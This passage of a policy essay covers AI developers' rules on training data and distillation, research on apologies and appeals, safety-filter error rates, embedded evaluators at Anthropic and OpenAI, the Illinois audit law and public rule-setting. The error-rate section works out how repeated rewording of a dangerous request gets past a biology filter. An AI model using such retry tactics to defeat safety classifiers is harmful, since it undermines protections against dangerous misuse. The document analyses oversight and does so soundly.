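A developer could take either of two consistent positions on training data. It could train on any text it can lawfully obtain, arguing that owners should have no veto because the public benefits. It would then have to let rivals train on its outputs if they opened accounts in their own names and paid the listed price, though not if they used stolen cards. Alternatively, it could let every author and website owner refuse to have their text used for training, and forbid rivals to train on its own outputs. OpenAI's position is inconsistent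 because it opposed an opt-out for British authors while its own terms forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs. A developer that switched to letting owners refuse would also have to do something about models it had already trained on text whose owners never had that chance, such as paying those owners.

Meta has moved towards the first position. Its licence for Llama 2, released in 2023, forbade people to use the model's outputs to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence, released a year later, allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama".

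A developer that lets rivals train on its outputs could still make exceptions for safety. It could exclude conversations about biology and hacking, but Anthropic says distillation can transfer dangerous abilities even without them. If Anthropic is right, the restriction should apply to the new model instead. The developer could allow a rival to train on its outputs provided that the rival has an outside evaluator test the new model and keeps the weights private if the test finds dangerous abilities. Models too small to be dangerous could skip the test. To show that the exception is about safety, the developer would have to submit its own models to the same test and hold its business partners to the same condition.

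This would cost the developer some sales, because rivals could use its model to build cheaper substitutes. The companies that most worry Anthropic allegedly bought access through resellers and would probably refuse an American evaluator, so the condition would be hardest to enforce against them. It would mainly help honest competitors, whom the current ban treats the same as fraudsters.

### Admitting fault

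Apologies are easy to write, so researchers have tried to find out whether an apology helps by itself or whether only the compensation that comes with it does. In the largest experiment, Basil Halperin, Benjamin Ho, John List and Ian Muir (2022) worked with the taxi company Uber and 1.5 million customers whose rides had been late. Some customers received an apology, some an apology with a $5 coupon, and some nothing. Those who received the coupon spent the most on later rides. Some apologies led customers to spend less than if they had received nothing, especially repeated apologies and those that promised to do better.

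An apology worked better than money in a smaller experiment on eBay. Johannes Abeler and colleagues (2010) arranged for a German seller to ask dissatisfied customers to withdraw their bad ratings. About 45% agreed after an apology, but fewer than a quarter did when offered €2.50 or €5 instead. The result may differ from Uber's because Uber's coupon came without conditions, while the eBay seller was paying for a favour, which may have felt like a bribe. Anthropic's payment to authors is more like the eBay offer, because they had to give up their legal claims to get it.

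Apologies for a moral wrong may work differently from apologies for bad service, such as a late taxi. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) showed people a videotaped interview with a job applicant accused of having filed an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of doing it on purpose, presumably because an employer learns more from an admission of dishonesty than from an admission of a mistake. If evidence of guilt later came out, however, an apology worked better. A court has already described Anthropic's pirated library in detail, so a denial would not help the company now. In another study of a job applicant with a false tax return, Roy Lewicki and colleagues (2016) found that accepting responsibility and offering to repair the damage mattered most in an apology, and asking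 for forgiveness mattered least.

The main risk to a developer of admitting wrongdoing is legal. A statement like "we knew this was wrong" could help the authors who rejected the Bartz settlement prove wilful infringement, for which US law allows far higher damages. Taking that risk would also make the statement believable. Experiments on "honest hypocrites" suggest that people forgive someone who admits to breaking a standard, but a developer that apologised for taking books while still opposing every way for authors to refuse would be acting inconsistently again.

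### Reasons, appeals and error rates

Users who think a company decides arbitrarily want reasons and a way to challenge mistakes. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act already requires social media platforms to explain why they removed a post and to let the person appeal. Platforms must also publish indicators of how often their automated tools are wrong. These duties don't cover the questions people ask a chatbot. Anthropic's visible fallbacks notify users of a block, but the notice doesn't let them contest it.

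Letting people appeal a decision seems to do little to improve how they feel about it. In an online experiment, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) showed people an unfavourable moderation decision and gave them various ways to appeal, or none. None of the appeal designs made the decision seem fairer, or the system more accountable or trustworthy, than having no appeal. Many people used their appeals to criticise automated moderation itself or the system's inconsistency, which a reviewer of a single case could not fix.

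Christina Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. People saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had made it. An AI developer would therefore probably gain more from correcting its filter's errors than from adding an appeals page, though appeals can help it find those errors.

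Published error rates would let outsiders judge the filter, provided the developer says which rate it means. Suppose that 100,000 biology requests include 50 dangerous ones, and that a filter blocks 45 of those and 5% of the harmless ones, or about 4,998. The share of blocks that are mistakes is:

4,998 ÷ (4,998 + 45) ≈ 0.99

The developer's 5% false positive rate and a critic's claim that 99% of the blocks are errors could both be accurate. Judging the filter also requires an estimate of the harm that the 45 dangerous requests could have done. The average doesn't show who bears the burden, since the false positive rate could be 5% overall but near 100% for virologists. A useful report would give both figures and break down the false positive rate by profession.

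The strongest objection to openness is that it helps attackers. The filter in this example misses one dangerous request in ten. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten wordings of a dangerous request would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. An attacker who knew the miss rate would know to keep trying. Cryptographers can publish a cipher's design because its security depends on a secret key, but a classifier has no key, and knowing its detailed rules makes it easier to evade. A developer can avoid most of this danger by publishing the false positives and a general description of the blocked topics, while giving the miss rate and the detailed rules only to an evaluator. Appeals are also fairly safe if the person has to prove her identity and a human expert decides, but experts are expensive and a researcher may need the answer the same afternoon.

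### Evaluators inside the companies

People who can't tell whether a developer's warnings are true need someone else to check them. In the Bayesian example with the sincere and self-serving developers, one independent test removed most of the effect of distrust. How much such tests help in 2026 depends on how independent the testers are.

From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no money from Anthropic but did use free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

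The access revealed something that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR used the private version of the same report to calculate that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

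Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but withholding it would also help Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't see the passages to judge. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Redactions aren't always this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it explicitly notes.

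In October Anthropic gave METR's staff wider access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see that information and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions within categories set in advance, and that it decides what falls within them. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although Dario Amodei had said a month earlier that evaluators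 should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

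Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter terms. OpenAI approves the staff, may request redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

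Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. METR has since published its disagreement with Anthropic, which is some evidence that its staff will criticise their hosts but does not address Gyges's point about authority.

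None of this work has yet examined the restriction that annoys biologists. METR studied the speed of research at Anthropic, while Apollo and Transluce will study whether OpenAI's models deceive or evade their developers. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which could in principle test whether the filter's wide safety margin is necessary. Publishing the answer would address the biologists' complaint more directly than more reports on research speed.

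### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring outside audits. The law, signed in July 2026, covers developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028 they must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must show the auditor unredacted documents but can set its own confidentiality rules.

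| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer |
| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment but used free tokens | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing and workspace | The developer |
| Who publishes? | METR | The assessors, but Transluce can't report on internal-only models | The developer, within 30 days of getting the report |
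| Who can redact? | Anthropic | OpenAI can request redactions | The developer |
| Can the developer end it? | Yes, as a voluntary arrangement | Yes, as a voluntary arrangement | No |

The developer's right to choose and pay its auditor is the weakest part of the Illinois law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that payment for the audit is the one financial link the law allows. An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid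 them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. AI safety is much harder to measure than pollution, so auditors would have more room for leniency, and repeating their work would require scarce experts. But a central fund and random assignment would be fairly easy to copy.

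Illinois audits also check whether a developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework, but the developer writes that framework itself, so a company that promises little could pass easily. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its August rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million of revenue about every 24 minutes. The threat of a bad report may therefore matter more than the fine, but the public and the state's officials will both receive the redacted version.

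Under the law, a developer can't cancel an audit after a bad year, as it could with a voluntary evaluator. Independent review was also very popular in Verasight's survey, though nobody asked whether people would believe a review by an auditor the developer had hired.

### Letting the public decide

Some people accept that AI needs limits but object to a few companies setting them. Experiments suggest that people follow a rule more readily when they helped choose it. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) had small groups play a game in which each person could cooperate or gain at the others' expense. The groups voted on whether to penalise selfish choices, and a computer then randomly either followed the vote or imposed an outcome. People cooperated more under the penalty when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. This difference held even among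 people who had voted the same way, so it wasn't only due to cooperative groups choosing the penalty.

Benjamin Olken (2010) found a similar effect outside the laboratory. He randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose a development project either at a meeting of representatives or by a direct vote. The vote changed which projects were chosen much less than it changed opinions about them. Villagers who had voted were far more satisfied and said they were more willing to contribute. But each villager had a real say in a local project, while an American adult would have about one vote in 270 million on an AI law and no vote on a company's filter.

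A citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of the public studies a question and makes recommendations, is more practical but leaves almost everyone else out of the decision. In a Belgian survey experiment, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) found that such a panel could reduce support for politicians who ignored its advice. A developer that convened an assembly and kept the right to ignore it would run the same risk, and would start with a worse reputation.

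In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's principles and showed less social bias. A developer can therefore train a model on publicly chosen rules, but nobody measured whether users found this model's refusals easier to accept. Anthropic also chose the method and decided what to do with the answers.

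Legislatures have clearer authority, but many people also distrust governments, and participants in the seven-country experiment only slightly preferred rules written by governments. Moving a decision to a government therefore helps most when people mainly object to the company's self-interest, as with limits on distillation, and helps less when they suspect the company and the government of working together.

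A legislature or an assembly could decide how to weigh a filter's errors, for example how many harmless questions it may block to stop one dangerous one. That is a judgement about values, on which a virologist or an AI engineer has no special authority. Neither body could supervise a filter that its developer adjusts every few months, so they could leave the technical work to the developer and an outside evaluator. The public would still need an estimate of the danger to judge how to weigh the errors, and the companies currently hold most of the evidence.
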